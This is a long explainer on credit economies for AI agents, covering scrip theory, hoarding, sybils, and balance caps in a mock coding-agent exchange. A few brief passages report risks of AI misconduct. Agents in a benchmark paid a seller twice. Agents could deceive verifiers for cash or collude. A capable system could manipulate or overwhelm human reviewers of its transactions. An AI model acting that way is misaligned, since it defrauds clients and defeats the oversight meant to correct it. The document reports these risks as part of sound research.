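# Work-credit economies for AI agents: earning credits, limiting hoarding, and the risks of autonomous spending

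## What a work-credit economy for AI agents is

In a work-credit economy, AI agents earn an internal currency for completed tasks and spend it on what they need for further work, especially computing time. An agent here is a program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The currency may be just numbers in a file. It is called scrip in older writing on shared computer systems, and credits or tokens in newer systems. In *Optimizing Scrip Systems*, Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2012) use "scrip" for an artificial currency that stands in for actual money, and note that their scrip dollars do not convert into real ones.

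wal.sh's *Agent Token Exchange* (2025), a mock economy for six coding agents, has a price list that lets one follow a single task from start to finish. Suppose a maintainer files a bug report and gives it priority two out of five. An agent with 10,000 credits takes it up and writes a fix. The maintainer runs the tests, finds that they pass, and closes the report. The software then adds 450 credits to the agent's balance: 300 for the priority, multiplied by 1.5 because the task was a bug. Later the agent meets a harder problem and sends it to Claude Opus, the most expensive language model on the list, at 15 credits per thousand word-fragments. A request of 5,000 fragments costs 75 credits. The agent gets its answer and has 10,375 credits left.

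The maintainer in this example is the verifier, the person or program that decides whether work counts as completed. A test program or another agent could also be the verifier. The choice matters because credits depend on the verifier's decision, so they reflect the quality of the work only as far as the verifier can judge it.

### Where the credits come from

The exchange minted the 450 credits, meaning it created them instead of taking them from another account. It destroys credits when an agent buys model time. Nothing keeps the two amounts equal. In wal.sh's one-day simulation, the six agents started with a total of 60,000 credits, earned 20,673 and spent 6,795, ending with 73,878.

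A wage can also come from someone else's balance, which moves existing credits instead of creating new ones. *EpochX* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a marketplace where people and agents post tasks for one another. Whoever posts a task puts up a bounty, which the platform immediately locks in escrow and releases only if the result is accepted.

A poster who pays the wage from a personal balance loses credits by accepting bad work, and so has a reason to inspect it. When the system mints the wage, the loss from a careless acceptance is spread across all other credit holders, because the new credits add to the claims on the same stock of machines and make each existing credit worth slightly less computing time. Minting does solve one problem that escrow leaves open, which is how anyone gets credits in the first place.

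### Four permissions

An agent can have four permissions over credits: to earn them, to hold them, to transfer them to other agents, and to spend them outside the system. Saying that an agent "has money" conflates these permissions, but a designer can grant each one without the next.

An agent can earn credits without holding them. Its operator may let the credits from a job pay for the rest of that job and cancel whatever remains at the end, or may add them to the account of the agent's owner. An agent holds credits when it keeps a balance from one job to the next and redeems it with the operator for computing time. This lets the agent save credits, which means it can also hoard them by accumulating well beyond what it will use.

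An agent may hold a balance but have no way to pay another agent. Agent Token Exchange comes close to this arrangement. Agents use their wallets to buy model time from the exchange, and several agents can pool credits for one expensive request, but that is a joint purchase, not a payment between agents. Loans between agents are only planned.

If agents can transfer credits, they can hire others. In EpochX, an agent that has claimed a task may split it into subtasks and post them to the marketplace, as long as their combined bounties don't exceed the original bounty. Transfers also make side payments, gifts and collusion possible. However, agents can spend credits only on what other participants in the marketplace offer.

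Spending outside the system means paying a party who never joined it, in money that party accepts. It is called autonomous spending when the agent decides on and makes the payment without a person's approval. An agent can have this permission without the other three. For example, *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that have earned nothing and use a client's wallet to buy financial data. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, agents paid again in 52 of 108 encounters. An operator could reverse such a mistake on an internal ledger with one entry, but here the money had settled with the seller, and an agent that later corrected its answer did not get it back.

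Operators tend to hand out these permissions as agents become more able. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that an agent's economic permissions should depend instead on how robust it is when tested, including whether it keeps to constraints, whether its claims hold up, and whether its behaviour stays aligned. The proposal rests on a finding that capability and robustness are uncorrelated, which might not hold for each new generation of models. Still, the double payments suggest a reason to test the two separately, since an agent can value a company correctly and still pay twice for the same filing.

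### Limits on earning, holding and spending

Three kinds of limit are easy to confuse because each is stated as a number of credits. A holding cap is the largest balance an agent may keep; the system refuses, removes or transfers any excess. A spending limit is the most an agent may pay in one transaction or period, whatever its balance. An earning limit is the most an agent may receive in a period.

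An agent that starts with nothing, earns 450 credits a day and spends 75 will hold 3,750 after ten days. A spending limit of 100 a day doesn't change this, because the agent never reaches it. An earning limit of 200 a day reduces the ten-day balance to 1,250, but the balance keeps growing. A holding cap of 1,000 stops the growth on the third day, but the agent can still spend all 1,000 at once on something foolish.

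A spending limit guards against sudden bad purchases, and a holding cap guards against agents slowly taking credits out of use. A spending limit can make hoarding worse, because an agent that isn't allowed to spend its income has to accumulate it. Agent Token Exchange limits spending in several ways but doesn't cap balances, so its record provides evidence only about spending limits.

### Why designers use credits at all

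An operator could give every agent a fixed budget, or let requests queue. The case for credits starts from scarcity. *ClawCoin* (2026), a proposal for a cryptocurrency meant for agents, points out that an agent without a paid-up budget for model use can neither reason nor act, and writes its finances as

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + R_t - K_t$$

where $T_t$ is the agent's balance at time $t$, $R_t$ its revenue and $K_t$ its running cost. Computing time is the one thing every agent must buy, which makes it the natural thing for a credit to be worth.

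Queues work badly when demand far exceeds supply and some jobs matter more than others. *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, 2005) considers this problem on PlanetLab, a network of machines shared by many research groups, where the load was many times what the system could carry. First come, first served ignores how much a user needs the machine, while a price roughly reflects that need because the user gives something up by asking. *A futures market in computer time* (Sutherland, 1968) had already described an auction in which the price of computer time moved with demand and the more important projects got better access.

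Credits also reward contribution. Kash and colleagues use the example of peer-to-peer networks, where many users took files and offered none. If users must spend credits to take files and can earn them by sharing, the incentive to free-ride disappears. This argument is harder to apply to software, because a program has no obvious reason to earn credits.

*Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) is an early proposal in which pieces of software pay one another for services and pay the machine for processor time and storage, so that prices guide their choices. By this local test, a component is useful to the rest of the system if it sells its output for more than its inputs cost, and no central planner has to work out which components are useful.

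*Diagon* (2026) is a testbed in which language-model agents post tasks, bid for them and carry them out. A task that attracts no bids goes into a pool, where its reward rises after each rejection until an agent accepts it. This matches tasks to agents without anyone having to know beforehand which agent is suited to a task or how hard the task is.

Even Shneidman and colleagues, who favour markets, concede that the idea keeps returning to computer science and has not caught on. They list the ways closed currencies go wrong: heavy users run out, hoarders and departing users drain the supply, and newcomers who arrive with a starting grant inflate it. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, suggest that the frictions that limit the growth of human firms, such as slow communication and the need to monitor staff, may constrain AI agents much less. If so, a great deal of agent work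 could happen inside large organisations that give instructions and set no internal prices. They also warn that, although AI agents are optimisers, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Credits steer an agent only if its choices respond to its balance, which should be measured in each system.

Much of the disagreement seems to depend on who owns the agents. One person running six agents on one project can set six budgets by hand, so a currency adds bookkeeping for a modest gain. The case for credits is much stronger when the agents belong to strangers with different aims, because no one can set budgets for all of them.

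### The sandbox economy and convertible credits

When agents with many owners trade with each other, it matters how much that trade affects everyone else. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, defines a sandbox economy as a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents transact. It describes these economies along two dimensions, origin and permeability. Origin is whether someone designed the economy or it emerged as agents spread. Permeability is the extent to which events inside and outside the economy can influence each other.

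Agent Token Exchange is intentional and almost impermeable. It isn't completely so because, in a working version, someone would have to pay for the model time that its credits buy. In the opposite case, an economy that is both emergent and fully permeable, agents take part in the human economy and there is no separate sandbox. Tomašev and colleagues think present trends lead towards this kind of economy. They also think a fully sealed economy would be useless, so the practical question is how much permeability to allow and where. No single designer can decide this, because permeability depends on what many parties choose to connect, so limiting it is a collective action problem.

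They suggest a special currency for agents as one form of partial insulation. Credits are convertible if their holder can exchange them for ordinary money or for goods outside the system. Making credits convertible need not change the task cycle. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes ERC-8183, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain under which a client funds a task, a provider submits the work, and an evaluator decides whether the locked payment is released or refunded. This is the same cycle as in EpochX, except that the payment is money.

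If credits can be exchanged for real money, nearly every rule about earning and spending them takes on a different meaning, starting with the rules on prices. In *Incentive Engineering*, Drexler and Miller reason that if a computational market is open and uses real currency, the long-run price of processor time inside it will follow the price of adding processors from outside. If the inside price were much higher, machine owners could profit by adding more. An operator who could previously set a credit's value by decree must now take the outside market into account.

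Fraud also becomes more serious when credits can be converted to money, because an agent that deceives the verifier gains cash rather than claims on computing time. Tomašev and colleagues argue more generally that exploitative behaviour contained in an impermeable sandbox becomes real fraud and causes real economic harm in a permeable one. Convertibility also weakens holding caps, since an agent near its cap can move the surplus into another currency and keep accumulating.

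Letting users buy credits with dollars also makes it harder to design a fair economy. Tomašev and colleagues consider giving every user the same starting sum of agent currency and letting their agents bid for computing power, so that ideally no user would prefer another's bundle to their own. Even in a closed system, this needs a defence against sybils, which are multiple identities that one participant runs to collect more than one share. They suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a distinct person. If users can buy credits with dollars, the equal grant is only a minimum, and users with more dollars can bid more.

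Convertibility has advantages. Shneidman and colleagues argued for using actual money on shared research machines, partly because an owner who would rent out a computer for euros may see no point in a currency that buys nothing elsewhere. They also noted that when the operators of online games refused to let players exchange in-game currency, players set up their own exchange markets. Such a market needs only a way to transfer currency between accounts and an outside buyer who wants it. Letting agents transfer credits may therefore go some way towards letting them spend outside the system, even if the rules forbid it.

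Tomašev and colleagues propose some human oversight of official exchanges between agent currency and ordinary money. In a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) go further, proposing that a person verify agents' financial transactions before they affect real-world systems. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the world, but every channel through which it does so is also a channel for harm, a tension they call the leakage problem. They do not expect human review to be enough on its own, because a capable system could manipulate the reviewers or send them more transactions than people can read.

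## Why hoarding harms a credit system: the babysitting co-op and the scrip model

A credit system can break down without fraud, bad work or any contact with outside money. The standard example is a babysitting co-op run by about 150 young couples with ties to Congress on Capitol Hill in Washington in the early 1970s. The couples paid one another in paper coupons. The co-op had too few coupons at first and too many later, and both times couples who would gladly have babysat for one another did not.

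### Two failures of one co-op

Two members of the co-op, Sweeney and Sweeney (1977), told its story in *Monetary Theory and the Great Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op Crisis*, and Paul Krugman later made it famous, for instance in Slate in 1998. Each coupon paid for half an hour of babysitting. New couples received twenty hours' worth of coupons and had to return the same amount when they left. The co-op also charged yearly dues in coupons to pay the members who ran it. It took in more than it paid out, so the number of coupons in circulation fell.

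Couples wanted a reserve of coupons for the evenings they expected to go out. As coupons became scarce, they tried to build that reserve by babysitting more and going out less. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so even couples who saved out of caution rather than greed reduced the others' income, which made the others more cautious too.

Krugman writes that the members, many of them lawyers, tried to solve the problem with a rule requiring every couple to go out at least twice a month. The rule didn't work, but issuing more coupons did. The co-op began giving new couples thirty hours' worth while still asking for only twenty back. Once people had a comfortable reserve, they went out again, which gave others the chance to earn.

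The new rule added ten hours' worth of coupons to the system for every couple that joined and later left. After a few years, most couples had enough coupons for all the evenings out they expected, so they saw no reason to babysit. Couples who wanted to go out had coupons but couldn't find a sitter.

In an ordinary market, the price of babysitting would have risen, but the co-op's rules fixed it. A passage from the Sweeneys, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The baby sitting co-op story, examined in light of the original source* (2011), blames the shortage of sitters on that fixed price. The Big Questions' *Nursery Tales* (2011) similarly objects that, in the slump, a couple desperate for coupons could have offered to babysit at half the usual rate. Both points seem right, and they limit the lesson to systems with posted prices. Such systems are common, however, and one example is Agent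 Token Exchange, which has a fixed list of rewards and model prices.

### A model with one request at a time

Kash and colleagues use the co-op as a cautionary tale and ask how much scrip a system should contain. Each round of their model goes as follows.

1. Chance picks one agent, which wants a job done.
2. Chance settles which of the other agents are able to do it. Each is able with probability $\beta$.
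3. The able agents decide whether to volunteer.
4. If the requester has a credit and at least one agent has volunteered, a volunteer drawn at random does the job and receives the credit.

The price of a job is always one credit. The requester gains utility $\gamma$ and the worker loses a smaller amount $\alpha$, so each completed job raises the population's total utility by $\gamma-\alpha$. Credits can only be used to pay for jobs. Agents discount the future at a rate $\delta$, so a benefit counts for less the later it comes.

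The agents' only decision is when to volunteer. A natural rule is a threshold strategy, under which an agent offers to work only while its balance is below some number $k$. An agent with few credits risks running out before it can earn again. An agent with many credits would pay the cost of a job today for a credit that it will need only after spending all the others. The best threshold is the largest $k$ for which

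$$\alpha \le \gamma\, E\!\left[\left(1-\frac{1-\delta}{n}\right)^{J}\right]$$

where $n$ measures the size of the population and $J$ is the number of rounds until an agent that starts with $k$ credits runs out. The right-hand side is what the last credit in the pile is worth today. In the example behind many of their graphs, a job costs the worker 0.08 of what it gives the requester, and $\delta$ is 0.97. At those values an agent would still work for a credit that it expected to spend a little over 80 of its own requests later. These are patient agents, and they hold large reserves.

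The companion paper *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012) proves that thresholds form an equilibrium, in which no agent gains much by changing its strategy alone. In a large population, one agent has almost no effect on how easy credits are to earn, so it faces fixed odds of earning and of needing to spend. A threshold is the best strategy when those odds are fixed. The agent needs to know only its own balance, and would gain almost nothing from knowing every other balance and the whole history.

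Each agent's best threshold also depends on the thresholds of the others. If other agents raise theirs, they volunteer more often and each job attracts more competitors. An agent that kept its old threshold would run out of scrip more often, so its best reply is to save more too. This is the same spiral as in the co-op, and the proof that an equilibrium exists relies on it. If every agent starts out always willing to work and then repeatedly switches to its best reply, the thresholds fall step by step until they reach an equilibrium. The result is approximate and requires a large population of patient agents.

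A scrip system can have several equilibria, always including one in which nobody works, because a credit that no one will accept isn't worth earning. Kash and colleagues give a hypothetical example with equilibria at thresholds of 0, 5 and 10. Agents do better at 5 than at 10, because fewer of them run out of credits when reserves are smaller. But the equilibrium at 5 is unstable. Thresholds that start slightly above 5 rise to 10, and those that start slightly below it fall to 0.

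### A small case

Take 1,000 identical agents with 2,000 credits between them, and suppose that costs and benefits lead each one to work only while it has fewer than four. Balances then run from 0 to 4. According to the companion paper, the share of agents holding $i$ credits settles at

$$d_i=\frac{\lambda^i}{1+\lambda+\lambda^2+\lambda^3+\lambda^4}$$

where $\lambda$ is whatever number makes the average balance come out right. For an average of 2 that number is 1, every term equals 1, and each of the five balances has one fifth of the agents. (The average checks: 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 add up to 10, and 10 divided by 5 is 2.) So 200 agents cannot pay for a job and 200 will not do one. One request in five fails for lack of a credit, in a population without a single hoarder.

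*Designing Practical Distributed Exchange for Online Communities* (2011) reaches the same answer in a separate model of token exchange. When the token supply per agent is half the threshold $K$, $1/(K+1)$ of the agents hold each possible balance. For a threshold of 4, that is again one fifth.

The even spread arises because each successful round moves one credit from one agent to another, and the reverse move is equally likely. In the long run every possible arrangement of the credits is equally likely, and in a large population nearly all arrangements have about the same proportion of agents at each balance. Kash and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents that each began with either nothing or five credits, and after only about three requests per agent the balances were very close to the predicted distribution. An operator who evened out all balances once would gain little, because the old distribution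 would soon return.

Putting other averages into the same formula, with the threshold held at 4, shows what the money supply does.

| Average balance | Agents that cannot pay | Agents that will not work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% | 5% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 5% | 46% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

The two columns mirror each other, but for most of the range an operator should worry about agents with no credits and can ignore those that have stopped working. A request always fails if the requester has no credit, but otherwise it needs only one willing agent that can do the job. If 1,000 agents are willing and each can do 1 per cent of jobs, at least one of them can do the job for more than 99.99 per cent of requests. At an average of 4 the priority reverses, because every agent is at its threshold and all work stops.

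The model probably understates the damage that scarcity did in the co-op. An agent chosen at random to make a request always spends a credit if it has one. Fear of running out makes agents work more, but it never makes them forgo a request. Kash and colleagues note that if some requests were worth more than others, an agent low on money might forgo the less valuable ones. The model would then include the other part of the co-op's slump, in which members stayed at home to save credits and so left others with fewer jobs.

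### More money helps until no one will work

The table holds the threshold at 4, but real agents would lower theirs as the supply of credits grew. With more credits in circulation, fewer requesters have no credits, so jobs come up more often and an agent can replace a spent credit sooner. It therefore needs a smaller reserve. Lower thresholds further reduce the number of agents with no credits. Kash and colleagues prove that the share of agents with no credits never rises as the supply grows, as long as there is still an equilibrium in which agents work.

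Once the average balance reaches some critical level, agents have so many credits that, whatever balance the others are willing to work up to, each does best by choosing a lower one. These thresholds fall to zero, so nobody works, and adding more credits does not restart work. This is the monetary crash, which happened in the co-op's second failure.

Welfare is highest just below the critical amount of credits and falls to zero just above it. An operator would maximize completed work by adding credits until the system is about to crash, but this is risky because the critical amount depends on costs and patience that the operator can only estimate. Since adding too many credits stops all work, while adding too few only leaves a few more agents unable to pay, Kash and colleagues suggest staying somewhat below the critical amount.

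They offer a way to estimate where it is from the agents' balances. On a logarithmic scale, the number of agents at each balance falls along a straight line, with a break where a group of agents with the same threshold reaches that threshold. In their example with two kinds of agent, whose thresholds are 20 and 13, the break at 13 is clear. An operator can use the thresholds to infer how the agents weigh effort against later benefits.

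An operator can also adjust the price of a job instead of the money supply. Halving the price has the same effect as doubling every balance. In other systems, starting grants for newcomers caused inflation. Here newcomers can join with nothing, and the operator lowers the price as the population grows, so no one has a reason to leave and rejoin for a fresh grant. Because the price can be adjusted, Kash and colleagues are not very worried about crashes, and treat one as a strong signal that the price needs changing. But their argument assumes that agents ignore future price changes when deciding what to do. An agent that expects the price to halve next week has a reason to postpone spending, because it expects its savings to buy twice as much then.

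### Hoarders and altruists

In the model, a hoarder is an agent with no threshold, so it always volunteers, however much scrip it already has. Kash and colleagues think such agents appear wherever people can accumulate something. They give the example of SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers to search for extraterrestrial signals. Some contributors returned fake results to climb its rankings, although a higher rank brought no reward.

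A hoarder does many jobs and asks for few in return, but it harms the economy by taking credits out of use. If ten of the 1,000 agents described earlier pile up 100 credits each, the other 990 share the remaining 1,000 of the 2,000 credits, or about one each. With thresholds still at 4, the share of them that cannot pay rises from 20 to about 46 per cent. In equilibrium the others respond to the scarcity by saving more, which makes it worse. Kash and colleagues prove the general result that, with a fixed money supply, welfare never rises as the proportion of hoarders grows, and in the example it falls a good deal.

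In the model, hoarding works like a cut in the money supply, so the operator can offset it by minting more credits. Hoarders also make minting safer. A crash happens when no one will accept a credit, but a hoarder always will, so credits keep some value and other agents keep some reason to earn them. Taken literally, the model implies that an operator with hoarders should mint without limit. Kash and colleagues don't believe this conclusion, because people probably hoard scrip only while it is scarce.

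Hoarders can still spend their credits later, however. If the operator mints 1,000 credits to replace the 1,000 held by the ten hoarders, and the hoarders then start to spend, the average balance in active use rises from about 2 towards 3. Whether this causes a boom or a crash depends on whether the new average exceeds the critical amount. The system's designer can see hoarding, as Kash and colleagues point out, but will find it harder to tell when it will end.

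Altruists work whether or not the requester can pay. Like extra money, they let more requests succeed and reduce everyone's need to save. This raises welfare until there are so many altruists that ordinary agents can rely on them and stop working. For one plausible set of values, in which each altruist can serve 1 per cent of requests and each agent makes one request a day, Kash and colleagues calculate that this happens with a little over 1,145 altruists, however large the population. With that many, altruists alone leave only about one request in 100,000 unserved, which is too rare for an ordinary agent to do even one job to guard against it. Requests are still served, but only by altruists. Gnutella, a file-sharing network in which 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half the responses, seems to have been in roughly this state.

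The theorem on small amounts of altruism also covers any free outside option, such as a free allowance of model time that an operator gives its AI agents. The allowance would help agents that have run out of credit, but it would also lower the amount of credit the system can hold before work stops.

### Sybils, pooling and loans

An agent can use sybils, or extra identities, to collect extra starting grants. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) shows that sybils help the agent even where newcomers get nothing, because the system draws a worker at random from the volunteers, and an agent with three names in the draw wins more often than an agent with one.

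How much this is worth depends on the ratio $R$ between an agent's chance of earning a credit when it volunteers and its chance of needing to spend one. If its threshold is $k$, the share of its requests that it can pay for is

$$\frac{R-R^{k+1}}{1-R^{k+1}}$$

or $k/(k+1)$ when $R$ is exactly 1. For a threshold of 4 that is four fifths, in agreement with the small case above. An agent at $R=0.5$ can pay for 48 per cent of its requests. Doubling its chance of earning takes it to 80 per cent, doubling again to 97, and once more to 99.7. The first extra identity is valuable to an agent that struggles to earn, and the later ones are worth almost nothing. A modest charge for each new identity should therefore deter most sybils, provided few agents are struggling.

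The charge has to come early because each agent that adds identities lowers the chances of agents that haven't, moving them into the range where an extra identity helps most.

A few sybils, or extra identities, can raise total welfare. Agents with sybils earn credits quickly, so they need smaller reserves and compete less for jobs once they have built those reserves. They can also nearly always pay for work, which creates jobs for others. In one example, total welfare rises once a fifth of the agents have two sybils each, but the remaining agents are worse off until that fifth has eight each. Kash and colleagues advise against relying on sybils because an operator can usually get the same gain by adding credits.

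Sybils are dangerous when an operator has already issued as many credits as the system can support. In their example with 10,000 agents, the system crashes at between 10.25 and 10.5 credits per agent. If a fifth of the agents create one sybil each, it crashes by 9.5 credits per agent, which was close to the ideal amount without sybils. An operator who mistakes the new accounts for new customers and mints credits for them adds to the surplus.

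Surprisingly, collusion mostly helps in this model. If a group of agents shares its credits, any member can pay as long as the group has some left. Two agents from the small case would each be out of credits about one time in five, but if they pooled their balances, the pool would be empty only about one time in 25. The group can therefore hold a smaller reserve than its members would separately, so it volunteers less often and leaves more jobs to outsiders. Large groups do much of their work internally, which takes paying jobs off the market, but outsiders still tend to benefit. As with sybils, the smaller need for reserves can cause a crash if the money supply is near its limit.

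This result depends on each member of the group doing its own jobs, a condition that AI agents may well not meet. If members can accept jobs and pass them to partners, each member is in effect an extra identity for the others, and the less favorable results on sybils apply. Kash and colleagues think that passing work on is implausible for file downloads but easy for computation. Agents that sell reasoning or code are selling computation, so they fall into the second case.

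Much of the gain from pooling comes from letting members spend their partners' credits when their own run out. Loans do the same without taking any jobs off the market. Krugman imagined the co-op's management lending coupons at interest to couples that run out. Couples would then need smaller reserves, and the management could encourage or discourage evenings out by changing the interest rate. The main weakness of loans is that borrowers may default. An agent that can take a new identity can leave its debts with the old one, so a loan scheme needs stronger control over identities than a scheme without loans.

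### What the model implies for a holding cap

Kash and colleagues do not analyse holding caps, so the conclusions here are inferences from their model. An ordinary agent already stops earning at its threshold, so in the small case a cap of 10 would never affect an agent with a threshold of 4. It would affect only hoarders, and the jobs they could no longer take for credits would go to agents that spend what they earn. This returns credits to use unless the operator destroys the excess, which would leave those credits as unavailable to other agents as if they were hoarded.

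A cap also removes the agents that would accept a credit when no one else would. An operator who has minted extra credits to make up for hoarding should withdraw them before imposing a cap. Otherwise, the hoarded credits that return to circulation may push the average per agent past the critical amount. In the earlier example, 1,000 agents would have 3,000 credits, an average of three each instead of the two the operator intended.

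With an average balance of 2 and a cap of 3, which is below the ordinary threshold, the formula gives 12 per cent of agents with no credits, down from 20, and 42 per cent at the cap, up from 20. More requests succeed, but the agents at the cap have no reason to work. This is harmless if every agent can do every job, but if only a few can do a particular job, those agents are likely to earn the most and therefore to be at the cap. A cap of 2 would stop the economy, because every agent would hold exactly two credits and none could earn another.

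Each agent's best threshold also depends on the thresholds other agents choose, which makes a tight cap riskier than these figures suggest. In the hypothetical case with equilibria at 0, 5 and 10, a cap of 7 should hold everyone at 7 and leave them better off than at 10. A cap of 4 would push everyone below the unstable equilibrium at 5. From there, each agent's best reply is to work a little less than the others, until no one works.

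In this model, the safest cap is therefore well above what ordinary agents choose to hold, which an operator can estimate from the distribution of balances. A milder tool is to favour the poorest volunteers when assigning jobs. Kash and colleagues cite later work by Johnson and colleagues (2014) showing that this raises welfare, but Kash and colleagues suspect it could also cause a crash by weakening the reason to save. The rules an agent exchange might adopt, such as balance caps and expiry dates, differ mainly in how much they restrict agents that are saving for a good reason.

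### Where AI agents may differ

Kash and colleagues did not test their predictions on a working scrip system, leaving that to future work. They also had people in mind, and several of their assumptions look doubtful for AI agents.

The scrip model's creators defend fixed prices mainly on practical grounds. Bargaining takes effort, floating prices invite speculation, and agents that control a scarce resource can form a cartel. They also expect competition to hold the price roughly steady anyway where many agents can do each job. The argument about effort is weaker for AI agents, because software can bargain easily. If prices do float, a surplus of credits should cause inflation rather than a crash. Prices for rare skills are harder to keep steady, because they can move a lot when few agents volunteer for each job.

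The model also has only one service, which agents buy from each other, so one agent's spending is always another's income. That is true of EpochX but not of Agent Token Exchange, where spent credits go to no other agent. An agent that saves credits there doesn't reduce anyone's income. It accumulates a claim on computing time, which becomes a problem if many agents redeem their claims in the same week. The co-op's lesson about hoarding therefore seems to apply only to credits that circulate among agents.

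Agents stop working at a threshold balance because work is a burden. A person tires of babysitting, but it isn't obvious that a language model minds another task, and if $\alpha$ is zero an agent has no reason ever to stop. Every agent is then a hoarder in the model's sense. The formula for balances still works without a threshold, and the share of agents with nothing is $1/(1+m)$ for an average balance of $m$. With an average of 2, a third of the agents cannot pay, compared with a fifth when everyone stops at 4. No crash occurs at any money supply. Kash and colleagues note that a related model by Hens and colleagues, in which providing service is no burden, has no crashes either. A holding cap looks much more attractive for such agents, since there is no crash to guard against and a cap of 4 would bring the share that cannot pay back down to a fifth.

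Experiments can test whether language-model agents behave like this, and *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (2026) follows 100 of them through a closed economy. Either way, each task may carry a cost for the agents' operators, who pay for the model time it uses.

Human preferences also change slowly and independently, so an operator can learn the critical amount by trial. Many AI agents may run on the same model, so one update could change all their thresholds overnight. If the operator had set the money supply close to the old version's limit, all the agents could stop taking jobs.

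Copying is the largest difference between the model and a system of AI agents. In the model, a sybil is an extra name that raises an agent's chances of being chosen for a job without increasing its ability to do jobs. A copy of an AI agent increases both, because it can do real work. Charging for identities would still discourage empty names, but an operator might want to allow working copies, and it can't tell the two apart until they have jobs to do.

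## Balance caps, expiry and spending limits: the Agent Token Exchange

The scrip model suggests setting a holding cap well above what ordinary agents save. Agent Token Exchange makes it possible to compare a cap with other ways to discourage hoarding, because wal.sh published each agent's income, spending and closing balance for one simulated day. Readers can apply a cap, an expiry date or a charge to those balances and see which agents lose. The exchange is one developer's design, described in a December 2025 research note with about 1,600 lines of code.

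### Wages and prices

Besides the 450 credits for closing a priority-two bug, the exchange pays for commits, which are saved changes to a project's code. A commit earns the agent's base rate, multiplied by one factor for the project and another for certain words in the commit message. If the agent called builder, with a base rate of 120, fixed that bug on an ordinary project and wrote "fix" in the message, the commit would earn 120 × 1 × 1.5 = 180 credits. Separate scripts pay the two rewards, so one repair can apparently collect both, for a total of 630 credits.

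Those 630 credits buy 42,000 word fragments from Claude Opus, at 15 credits per thousand, or 6.3 million from the cheap model that builder uses for coding, at 0.1 credits per thousand. An agent that works with cheap models therefore earns far more than it needs for its own work.

The Opus price was also out of date. According to a later correction on wal.sh, 15 matches the price in dollars, per million fragments of input, of an older version of Opus. When the correction appeared, the current version cost $5 and Claude Sonnet, the mid-priced model, cost $3. The exchange charged five times as much for Opus as for Sonnet, when the real ratio was under two.

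### One simulated day

Each agent started the day with 10,000 credits.

| Agent | Earned | Spent | Closing balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude | 3,255 | 3,935 | 9,320 |
| builder | 5,538 | 977 | 14,561 |
| observer | 4,260 | 284 | 13,976 |
| lambda | 4,103 | 105 | 13,998 |
| spark | 1,978 | 1,419 | 10,559 |
| zero | 1,539 | 75 | 11,464 |
| All six | 20,673 | 6,795 | 73,878 |

The agents spent about a third of what they earned, and five of the six ended the day with more credits than they started with. The exception, claude, relied on Opus. If nearly all its spending went on that model, the up-to-date price would have cut its bill to about 1,300 credits, and its balance would also have grown.

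Agents spent few credits for different reasons. The agent zero spent 75 credits, which is enough for 750,000 fragments on the cheapest model. The agent lambda mainly uses Opus, and its 105 credits would have bought only 7,000 Opus fragments, so it seems to have bought hardly anything.

Credits pile up in the simulation because agents earn more than they spend, not because they deliberately save. The published code selects a model based on the agent's name and the type of task, regardless of the agent's balance. The simulation therefore can't show how an agent would react to a cap or a charge, so any claim about incentives has to come from reasoning about what the agent would gain.

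If the same day repeated for two weeks, claude would have 500 credits left and builder would have more than 73,000. Project budgets might stop the growth sooner. The four budgets in the published code total 130,000 credits, which would cover a little over six days of wages at the simulated rate if every wage counts against them.

The spending limits are 500 credits per transaction, 1,000 per hour and 10,000 per day, and an agent must always keep 500 in reserve. In the log, the software refuses one purchase of 660 credits, and another of 195 because it would have raised that hour's spending from 810 to 1,005. According to wal.sh, claude often hit these limits, and they kept every agent from exhausting its reserves.

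The evidence for that last claim is weak because wal.sh reports no run without the limits. The other five agents each spent less than 1,500 credits, and even claude used under 40 per cent of its daily allowance. The limits did delay some of claude's purchases, and a refused purchase leaves the credits in the balance.

The spending limits offer some protection against all six agents redeeming their savings at once, because together they can spend at most 6,000 credits in any hour. That is still about 21 times the day's hourly average, so an operator would need a lot of spare capacity.

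### Four rules applied to the same balances

The next table shows what four anti-hoarding rules would add to or take from each closing balance, rounded to whole credits. The cap removes everything above 12,000 at the end of the day. Under the expiry rule, unspent wages expire at midnight, and agents spend new wages before old savings. A one-day limit is harsh, but with a longer one no wages would expire within a one-day record. Demurrage takes 1 per cent of every balance, which was the monthly charge on the Wära, a German currency of the late 1920s and early 1930s.

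The levy comes from *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues, 2022). In the paper, agents bid points called karma for a shared resource and gain karma when they give way to others. One version, with an average balance of 10, charges a levy of $0.005k^2$ on a balance of $k$ and shares the proceeds equally. Scaled to the exchange's average balance of 12,313 credits, the levy on a balance of $b$ is $0.05\,b^2/12{,}313$. An agent with the average balance pays 5 per cent of it, and one with twice the average pays 10 per cent, before each agent receives its equal share of the proceeds.

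| Agent | Cap of 12,000 | One-day expiry | 1% demurrage | Levy, shared equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude | 0 | 0 | −93 | +279 |
| builder | −2,561 | −4,561 | −146 | −229 |
| observer | −1,976 | −3,976 | −140 | −162 |
| lambda | −1,998 | −3,998 | −140 | −164 |
| spark | 0 | −559 | −106 | +179 |
| zero | 0 | −1,464 | −115 | +98 |
| All six | −6,535 | −14,558 | −739 | 0 |

The cap takes credits only from the three richest agents, which are also the three that earned the most. Once an agent has 12,000 credits, earning more is useful only if it will spend them before the sweep. On the simulated day, builder spent 977 credits, which it could have earned with 18 per cent of its work. Lambda could have earned what it spent with under 3 per cent of its work. If credits were their only reason to work, the most productive agents would nearly stop working once they reached the cap.

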